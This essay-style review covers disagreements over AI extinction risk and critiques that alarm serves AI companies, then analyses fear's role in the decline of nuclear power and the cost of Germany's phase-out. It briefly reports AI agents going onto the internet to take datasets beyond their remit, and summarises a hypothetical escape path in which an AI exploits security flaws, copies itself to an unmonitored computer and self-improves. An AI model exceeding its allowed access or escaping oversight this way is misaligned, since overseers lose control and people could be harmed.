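The value of *r* also needs an argument, and it can be negative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a period of rapid AI progress. A one-month pause at the start lowers total risk, and does so by more than twice as much if developers move their computing power into safety research. In the standard case, a one-month pause after about month 16 increases total risk, because people are already living with a dangerous model by then and new safety knowledge can remove little of the future risk that remains.

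Finally, *C* has to include the people who die while they wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without radical changes in medicine. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

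*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its baseline model, AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, yet a planner who cares about everyone's welfare should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. Much of the difference seems to arise because this model counts extra wealth as the benefit, while Bostrom's counts longer lives. People value extra wealth less as they get richer, but they still place a high value on being saved from death. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on showing that superintelligence would greatly extend lives, and that AI short of superintelligence could not do so nearly as soon.

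### Which premises the two camps reject

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to locate the disagreement using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to extract each guest's reasoning about AI and break it into premises. On extinction risk, they paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, excluding pairs from the same person, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 percent of these, the two conclusions could not both be true. The researchers then used the models to look for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

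| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the pairs | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present or past facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |
| Definitions | 5% | 4% |

In terms of the formula, the two camps mostly agree that *L* would be terrible and disagree about *p* and *r*. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements. The guests are not a representative sample, and some of their forecasts date from 2018.

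The optimists rejected different steps of the loss-of-control argument. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Five argued that AI would lack the urge to dominate, because that urge comes from evolution and AI is designed by people. Eight thought the real danger was people misusing AI. The most common argument on the other side, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would push humanity aside.

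Koçak and colleagues examine one disagreement in detail, between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the survey of sceptics. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that engineers can add safeguards as they go, as they did with jet engines over decades. He also expects good AI systems to keep rogue ones in check, and says that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that the history of countermeasures is irrelevant to a failure that allows no second chance.

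The history LeCun cites is real, but it includes only failures that people survived. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee of permanent safety, a standard that no technology meets. The unequal-errors rule requires only a comparison of risks and costs.

Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the fear of extinction is a testable claim. Andreessen says it makes no testable predictions. He also says it contradicts itself, because it requires an AI clever enough to destroy the world but dim enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky answers with a sequence of events in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet, copies itself to a computer that nobody is watching closely, and improves itself there until it can kill everyone. Researchers can test the early parts of that sequence, such as whether a system can find security flaws, but not the last part, so Andreessen could accept all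 their results and still call the conclusion speculation.

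## The view that alarm about AI serves the companies that build it

A third group of critics agrees with Andreessen that the fear of extinction is a panic, but traces it to the heads of the AI companies. These critics also want governments to hold developers responsible for the harm their products already do, whereas Andreessen wants governments to leave developers alone. Luccioni and LaCroix developed this position in detail in November 2026, starting from the vagueness of the word "AI".

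### From a vague word to a powerful agent

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" does not refer to a single thing. Researchers coined the term in the 1950s, largely to attract funding for a summer workshop, and people now use it for algorithms, chatbots, data centres and machines that nobody has built, so a claim about one may not hold for another. A large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) and a much smaller program can both help detect breast cancer in medical images, but their environmental impacts differ immensely. Anyone selling large models benefits from this vagueness. Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI", although the programs most useful for climate research are mostly far smaller than the ones that new data centres run.

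In the next step of the argument, frightened people talk about all these things as if they were one powerful agent with a will of its own. Luccioni and LaCroix think many of the industry's opponents make this mistake too. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on an AI research institute in Montréal, and protest posters show anything from killer robots to water-use figures. The protesters want to hurt the industry, but they repeat its sales talk when they treat AI as a single unstoppable force.

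The companies then benefit in several ways. A technology that could end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful, so the warning also advertises the product. While people argue about whether a future system might escape, they pay less attention to strained power grids, invasive surveillance and the use of artists' work without permission. An unprecedented threat also seems to justify special licences and costly compliance checks, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Large firms therefore have a motive to support regulation, much as bootleggers gained from bans on legal alcohol sales, although the AI firms also make the product they describe as dangerous.

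Luccioni and LaCroix add that talk of autonomous machines helps companies escape blame. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents went onto the internet to get at datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that OpenAI's security failure was treated as a quirk of rogue software. The incident could be both, since a court can hold a company liable while engineers investigate why its agents acted as they did.

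The point about language is good, and Lind made a similar one in arguing that existing laws are mostly enough. But it weakens careless warnings more than careful ones. The argument about loss of control concerns systems that plan and act on goals, and Carlsmith's premises would work just as well without the word "AI".

Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that whether rules favour large firms depends on the rules. They mention an American executive order whose reporting requirements covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They criticise it as quickly outdated, but a threshold like that spares small developers and puts the burden on the largest.

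### The departure from Cohen

Cohen's moral entrepreneurs condemned other people's behaviour, but Luccioni and LaCroix say the leading voices in the AI panic are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies building the technology. The target of the public's fear has also changed, from a despised group of teenagers to an imaginary, all-powerful version of commercial software.

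Goode might not accept software as a folk devil. In that case, calling alarm about AI a moral panic depends, as with reactors, on showing that the alarm is out of proportion to the danger. Luccioni and LaCroix offer little evidence of this. They treat superintelligence as speculation that may never come true. The research they cite on exaggerated fears is about AI companions, and whether a chatbot makes its users lonely has little to do with whether people could control a superintelligence.

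### Fear as a sales pitch

Some critics suspect that alarm about AI is a form of advertising. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applied the term to the events of September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", as Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

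Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies this valuable need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. He thinks the warnings help sales whether or not the speakers intend it. His own research gives some reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If companies thought that terror attracted customers, they would probably use some of it in their advertisements.

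Investors may react differently from customers. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and made people worry. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but the explanation is plausible, and nobody in this debate has produced evidence that the warnings brought in investment.

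### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The claim about distraction is easier to test. The journal *Nature* made it in a 2023 editorial, and Hoes and Gilardi tested it with three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they could not later choose the ones that best suited the results.

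Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

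The catastrophe headlines frightened people, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but they did not.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines when first measured | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|---|
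| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they occurred | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

Only the February increase in perceived capability was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The drop of 0.42 in May, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but the results count against any large or consistent distraction effect. Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

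Survey respondents can rate both kinds of harm highly, but editors have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Catastrophic risk could therefore crowd other subjects off their agendas even if it changed nobody's ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for three years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

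Evidence about institutions is mostly anecdotal. Kayser-Bril (2026) says in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that European Commission documents from years such as 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules drawn up by American companies. A few months later, he says, she pushed to water down the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits the theory, but the release of ChatGPT between 2021 and 2023 could also explain the Commission's new concern, and companies would have lobbied against the Act even without the warnings about extinction.

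Swoboda and colleagues give counterexamples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that cities and even countries have halted data-centre construction, so worry about extinction has evidently not stopped complaints about local power supplies. To settle the matter, someone would have to track news coverage, parliamentary time and research grants over several years.

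### People who warn at their own expense

Scott Alexander of "AI 2027" rejects this view entirely in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10 percent or higher. The sample was far larger than the one behind the figure Harris publicised.

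Alexander also points to people who spoke out without a financial motive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was debating the danger of AI in 2013, before either company existed and when he had no job in technology.

Insiders and outsiders are harder to tell apart than Alexander suggests. He names Paul Christiano among those who left. Christiano did leave OpenAI in 2021, but Axios reported a month before Alexander's essay that Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, predicts that Coxon will soon have another well-paid job in AI safety.

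Yet Karpf doesn't accuse Coxon of lying. Like Jacobin, he thinks these people believe what they say. Alexander gives strong evidence against a deliberate plot, but it doesn't refute critics who say sincere warnings can still generate hype. Karpf mainly worries that the believers consider themselves uniquely fit to manage the danger and will want the industry to regulate itself.

### What Anthropic asked Congress for

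If companies raise the alarm to get strict rules that only they can meet, they should be lobbying for strict rules. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

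Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after an outcry.

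The draft counts against the idea that Anthropic wants a heavy licensing system to keep out competitors. But it fits the suspicion that a company can use its reputation for caution to get lenient national rules in place of tougher local ones. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) raises a related concern about Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development. It points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A slowdown could protect its lead.

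However, much of the anger at Anthropic's draft bill came from people who fear an AI catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected even the company's defence of it. Critics who say alarm serves the companies have to explain why some of the most alarmed people tried to stop one of them from getting the law it wanted.

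A warning can be both profitable and true. Locksmiths, for example, profit from warnings about burglary, which is a real danger. But if a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, people can't learn from the warning whether the danger is real and have to rely on other evidence.

### Makers who said their products were safe

Nuclear companies and the makers of GM crops told the public that their products were safe. Kayser-Bril says the nuclear industry always minimised the risk or the scale of accidents. He also contrasts AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to call for more research. The businesses that gained from alarm about reactors were competitors, such as the fossil-fuel interests that lobbied against nuclear power.

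People had good reason to discount a reactor builder's assurances, because the builder gained if they believed them. By the same reasoning, a company's admission that its own product is dangerous should carry extra weight, unless the admission helps to sell the product. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon, a former employee, says that many executives tone down their fears for the press and express more fear in private. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that executives don't expect fear to sell the product, since a company that was advertising with fear would have reason to express more of it in public than in private.

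## Whether fear stopped the building of nuclear power plants

American utilities ordered 44 nuclear reactors in 1973, a record. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected the country to have more than 1,000 by 2000. In 2023 the country had 93. People who say that panic keeps useful technologies from those who need them often cite this shortfall and blame it on the protesters of the 1970s and the accident at Three Mile Island. Their claim depends on whether utilities would have built the missing reactors if people had been less afraid.

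### The campaign against reactors

Americans at first welcomed nuclear power. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, cites a 1956 poll in which 69 percent of respondents had no fear of a plant in their community. Alarm about radiation grew out of a scientific dispute over fallout from bomb tests. In the early 1960s, local objections helped end plans for reactors in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California.

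Opponents then took their case to licensing hearings and the courts. In 1971 the lawyer Anthony Roisman won a ruling over two reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The ruling forced the AEC to look much more broadly at the environmental effects of every plant under construction or review. That year the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of a few hundred people founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, questioned whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. They had reason to ask, because in the late 1960s utilities had begun ordering reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had run one larger than about 200.

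The group thought the press was paying too little attention, so in November 1972 it recruited Ralph Nader, famous for his campaign for safer cars. Nader told about 3 million television viewers that nuclear power was not worth having because the possible accidents were too catastrophic. Two years later he wanted every existing plant shut down, which was more than the scientists were asking for. Protesters also began to occupy building sites. In February 1975 farmers and students occupied one at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built its reactor there. In May 1977 about 2,000 people demonstrated at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them.

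The campaign did not persuade most Americans. In a Harris poll of August 1975, 63 percent wanted more nuclear power and 19 percent did not. In 1976 voters in seven states rejected restrictions on it, in California by two to one. But many people were badly misinformed. In a 1975 Harris poll, 39 percent thought a failure at a plant could cause a massive nuclear explosion. Such an explosion is impossible because the fissionable form of uranium makes up only about 3 percent of reactor fuel, and a uranium bomb needs 80 percent or more. In 1978 college students and members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon ranked thirty hazards by their present risk of death, and both groups put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and cars.

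That ranking was out of proportion to what was known at the time. The doubts about emergency cooling were more reasonable. Even Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics and prominent defender of nuclear power, admitted at a public hearing that he could not be certain the safety systems would work as designed.

### The accident and the polls

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a utility that covers up a near-meltdown, opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. A physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could leave an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, happened twelve days after the film opened.

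The accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to very little radiation. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people in the area received an average of 1.7 millirem, less than the average person gets from background radiation in two days. The highest dose outside the plant was about 83 millirem, roughly that of two mammograms. A team from three federal agencies estimated that the radiation would cause about one extra death from cancer among people living within fifty miles. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist who represented an anti-nuclear group, told Congress that the deaths might run into the thousands. His theory required high doses far from the plant, but federal officials said aerial surveys had shown that radiation decreased with distance.

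Support for nuclear power dropped sharply after the Three Mile Island accident, but most Americans did not want to abandon it. In a *New York Times*–CBS poll, the share who approved of building more plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent a week after the accident, while disapproval rose from 21 to 41 percent. Approval of a plant in the respondent's own community fell from 55 to 38 percent. In a Gallup poll taken within days of the accident, 63 percent thought it important to build more plants, and 65 percent opposed closing all the existing ones.

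### The collapse in orders before 1979

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came too late to explain why American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause …?*, examined when companies started, finished and cancelled their reactors. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. In *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

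They put much of this down to slower growth in demand for electricity. From about 1960, demand had grown by around 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every ten years. After the oil shocks of the 1970s it grew by around 3 percent a year, a rate that takes more than 23 years to double it. Utilities that had planned for the faster growth had far too many plants on the way. Utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than customers need at the yearly peak. By 1975 they had 35 percent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 percent or above through 1984.

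High interest rates made the problem worse. The owner of a nuclear plant spends most of the money before selling any electricity, so interest builds up for years. American rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. At that rate, a dollar borrowed seven years before a plant opens grows to $3.58 by opening day, compared with $1.61 at 7 percent.

Walker describes the same slump from inside the industry. By November 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of 191 nuclear projects and cancelled another 9. They also cut back on coal plants, though by less, and fear of radiation cannot explain those cuts.

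The boom before the slump was also partly artificial. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold whole plants at fixed prices to create demand, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Builders often started work with as little as 10 percent of the design complete, which led to expensive changes later. A forecast of 1,000 reactors based on those years would probably have been too high even if nobody had protested.

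Orders slumped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident did not cause the slump. The anti-nuclear movement may have contributed, since it was active well before then. *Forbes* wrote in September 1975 that the movement had "certainly slowed the expansion of nuclear power". Sixty percent of the cancellations also came after the accident. Koomey and Hultman accept that it delayed some unfinished plants and made them more expensive. They include the industry's damaged credibility among their five main causes, but do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

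### An imaginary United States without the accident

Poberejsky and Gex did try to measure the effect. They used a synthetic control, a method for estimating a counterfactual when an event happens in one country and no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison. The researcher mixes several other countries together, choosing each one's weight so that the mixture follows the real country as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect in any later year is then

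effect = real US total − (*w*₁ × total in country 1 + *w*₂ × total in country 2 + …)

where each *w* is a country's weight. If the mixture keeps adding reactors after 1979 and the real United States does not, the method attributes the gap to the accident.

| Year | Real US reactors | Synthetic US reactors | Missing reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 | −29 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 | −3 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 | 85 |
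| 2000 | 105 | 225 | 120 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 | 190 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 | 188 |

Poberejsky and Gex conclude that the United States built about 200 fewer reactors because of the accident. In the table, however, the synthetic country added 67 reactors during the 1970s, while the real one added 41. The synthetic country was already adding reactors much faster before the accident, so some of the later gap may be a continuation of that difference rather than an effect of the accident.

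The choice of countries matters even more. Poberejsky and Gex thought that Belgium, Spain and Sweden would distort the comparison, because they too tightened their rules and cut back on building. They preferred countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union. This is sensible if Belgium, Spain and Sweden stopped because of the accident, but if they stopped because demand had slowed, the comparison leaves out the countries most like the United States. Nivola (2004), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Energy in the United States*, points out that orders ceased after the accident in all but three other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whatever their system of regulation. He thinks bad market conditions are a more plausible explanation than hysteria in so many countries at once.

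Poberejsky and Gex note that the regulator issued 23 construction permits in 1974 and none between 1979 and 2012, which they call a de facto moratorium. But a regulator can only approve plants that somebody wants to build, and utilities had ordered just 11 reactors from 1975 to 1978.

The evidence about unfinished plants is stronger. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, 94 American reactors were under construction, and utilities eventually completed 52 and abandoned 42. They cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only 3 before the accident. A company that abandons a half-built plant loses what it has already spent, so the prospects for these plants must have worsened considerably. New safety rules and public hostility are likely explanations, but in the same years interest rates peaked and utilities had more generating capacity than they could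 use.

### Chernobyl and the fossil-fuel lobby

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) counted operating reactors in 34 countries and found that growth dropped abruptly after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, mostly in the 15 countries that were democracies. The number of American reactors had kept rising through the early 1980s, despite the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

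Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about the research, quotes an estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants. The number seems to come from the most basic version of the analysis, in which each country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before it. Multiplying 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389. In versions that allow for national income or for each country's own trend, the yearly drop is at least twice as large. All of these versions compare the years before 1986 with the years after, so if building slowed for some other reason in the 1980s, they may still attribute that slowdown to Chernobyl.

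Makarin and colleagues focused mainly on who took advantage of the fear. Coal and oil companies had opposed nuclear power since the 1950s because it competed with them. In 1970, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which campaigned against reactors.

To see what changed after Chernobyl, the researchers matched fossil-fuel companies' donations to votes in Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before the accident, members who received more of this money were no less likely than other members to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards they were less likely to, and the change came mostly in close votes. Fossil-fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40 percent relative to those of other companies in the 1986 election cycle, though this estimate is imprecise.

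After Chernobyl, newspapers that already relied more on advertising from fossil-fuel companies published more anti-nuclear articles. A doubling of the companies' share of a newspaper's advertising was associated with an increase of roughly 20 percent in these articles. The companies did not buy more advertising after the accident.

In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, these MPs gave an extra 0.128 anti-nuclear speeches a month relative to their colleagues, a large increase when the average for all MPs was 0.021. They did not speak more about hospitals or health, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar increase in anti-nuclear speeches, so general concern for public safety probably does not explain the change.

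This is good evidence that rival industries exploited the alarm. It does not show how many reactors they stopped, because the researchers do not connect the votes, articles and speeches to decisions about particular plants. Parliament hardly ever voted on nuclear power in those years. An earlier summary of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), adds that growth slowed more in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuel. Either lobbying or cheap coal could explain that pattern.

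### Why the studies disagree about the date

The studies give different dates largely because they count reactors at different stages. Worldwide, a reactor has taken almost seven and a half years on average to go from the start of construction to commercial operation. In the United States, that time had reached twelve years by 1990. A collapse in orders in 1974 therefore shows up in the number of operating reactors only in the 1980s.

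| Study | What it counts | Start of the decline | Estimated loss | What it has trouble separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey and Hultman | US orders, construction permits and cancellations | About 1974 | None given | The contributions of the different causes |
| Poberejsky and Gex | US reactors, apparently from the start of construction | 1979 | About 200 US reactors | The accident and the economic troubles of the same years |
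| Makarin and colleagues | Operating reactors in 34 countries | 1986 | 389 worldwide | Chernobyl and the earlier fall in orders |

Marginal Revolution cites the graph of operating reactors as evidence that Three Mile Island had very little effect on construction. However, the plants that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered about a decade earlier, so the number of operating reactors would have kept rising for a while even if the accident had immediately ended all new projects.

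Chernobyl can have had only a limited effect on nuclear construction in the United States. Utilities there had placed no orders for eight years, so the disaster could delay or stop only unfinished plants. It may have mattered more in countries that were still ordering plants. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) also treats the disaster as only one factor in the industry's troubles.

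The estimates of 200 and 389 reactors can't be added together because the second includes the United States. Both groups of economists also estimate the harm from the fossil fuels that countries burned instead, and any error in the number of reactors never built carries over into those estimates.

### Safety rules, costs and France

Fear may have hindered construction more by raising costs than by turning voters against reactors. Nivola cites one estimate that standards introduced after Three Mile Island accounted for as much as 60 percent of the capital cost of plants completed later. If that estimate is right and panic produced the standards, panic made American reactors far more expensive.

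Other research on costs suggests that regulation mattered less. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the cost of American plants item by item and traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. They found that safety regulation explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. But stricter inspections may have led to some of the extra supervision, so the effects of regulation and bad management are hard to separate.

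Many of the new rules also addressed real faults. President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that operators had received shallow training and worked in a confusing control room. A similar accident had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but an operator stopped the loss of coolant in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation from the AEC, effectively warned other plants. After Three Mile Island the NRC demanded better training and instruments, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. American reactors produced 50 to 60 percent of their maximum possible output in the 1970s and about 70 percent a decade later, an improvement Walker attributes partly to the reforms.

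The accident had shown why rules like these were needed. Public pressure probably helped to bring them in, but it would be unfair to call them a product of panic.

Fear is more likely to have raised the cost of nuclear plants through local opposition. According to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If higher wages or land prices were the reason, coal plants should have cost more there too. An August 1980 rule gave local opponents another way to delay nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would no longer license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan, and it could not force a state or county to help prepare one. Several members of Congress had warned that such a rule would let local governments veto reactors.

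In 1992 Congress replaced the separate licences for building and running a reactor with a single procedure, but by 2004 nobody had ordered a new reactor. Electricity from a new nuclear plant would then have cost an average of 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour over the plant's life, compared with 4.2 cents for coal. Nivola takes this as evidence that cost was the main barrier. He is probably right about 2004, although reactors were expensive partly because of earlier rules and delays.

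France, the usual counterexample, kept building after Three Mile Island and by 1985 had 43 reactors, more than any country except the United States. Nivola agrees that the French industry met less political resistance than the American one, which supports the idea that fear held America back. But French utilities lacked America's vast supplies of coal and gas, so they had a stronger reason than American ones to build reactors, whatever the public thought. Koomey and Hultman also point out that costs rose in France too, without any accident comparable to Three Mile Island.

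### How much of the decline fear can explain

Nobody has directly measured how large a part fear played in stopping the building of nuclear power plants. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of econometric studies of how accidents affect nuclear policy and construction. But the dates when American plants were cancelled allow a rough estimate.

Forty percent of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island, when polls showed strong support for nuclear power and demand for electricity had already slumped. If fear caused none of these but was decisive in half of the rest, through hostile politics, excessive rules or nervous investors, it caused 30 percent of all cancellations. If it was decisive in a quarter of the rest, it caused 15 percent. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the anti-nuclear movement was raising costs before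 1979, or lower, because utilities had so much spare capacity in the early 1980s. A share between a sixth and a third seems plausible, which would make fear a substantial cause of the American decline but not the main one. What the accident revealed also justified part of that fear.

Fear's effect on reactors that were never ordered is harder to judge. Few utilities would have wanted new ones in the 1980s anyway. But Poberejsky and Gex argue that the industry lost its experience because of the long pause, so when building resumed, each plant was once again the first of its kind. The cost of two reactors in Georgia, the first new ones in decades, rose from an original estimate of $14 billion to $23 billion. If fear lengthened the pause, it may have affected the cost of reactors today more than the number the country lost in 1980.

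Demand for electricity can outweigh a bad reputation, even at Three Mile Island. Energy Monitor (2026) reports that Microsoft has signed a deal to support the planned restart of the site's undamaged reactor.

Fear could explain more of the decline in countries where governments made the decisions. The clearest example is Germany's decision to close reactors that were already running. In March 2011, three days after the accident at Fukushima, the German government cancelled its plan to let nuclear plants operate for longer. Within three months it had committed to closing them all by 2022, before investigators had established what caused the accident or what harm it had done.

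## What giving up nuclear power cost

Germany provides the best evidence on the cost of giving up nuclear power, because its government shut working reactors suddenly and for political reasons. On 15 March 2011 it took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline, and it soon decided never to restart them. Two more had closed by the end of 2017. In most other countries the lost reactors were never built, so any estimate of the cost depends on a guess about how many there would have been.

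### Coal in place of reactors in Germany

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, worked out which power plants generated more electricity after the closures. They trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict each plant's output from demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. A simple comparison of the years before and after would have been misleading, because coal became much cheaper after 2011 and wind and solar power grew quickly. They treated every border connection as a power plant so that imports could respond too.

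They then ran the model twice for each hour from 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors still running at about 80 percent of capacity. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the closures. On data held back from training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in hourly output and 93 percent of the variation in yearly output. The cost estimates depend mostly on monthly and yearly totals, so the hourly errors matter less.

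In an average year the closures removed 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Plants burning hard coal made up 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and lignite, a dirtier brown coal, supplied most of the rest. Jarvis and colleagues priced the consequences in 2017 dollars:

| Consequence | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
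| Climate damage, at $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide | $1.8 billion |
| Higher operating costs and imports | $1.6 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −$0.2 billion |
| Total, before rounding | $12.2 billion |

The largest item is about 1,100 extra deaths a year, valued at $7.9 million each.

Jarvis and colleagues first released the $12 billion figure in 2019, but in their 2022 article they estimated the cost at only €3 to €8 billion a year. Exchange rates explain little of the drop, since $12.2 billion was worth nearly €11 billion in 2017. Coal and imports still replace most of the lost electricity in the article, so the difference probably comes from how many deaths the researchers attributed to the pollution and how they valued those deaths.

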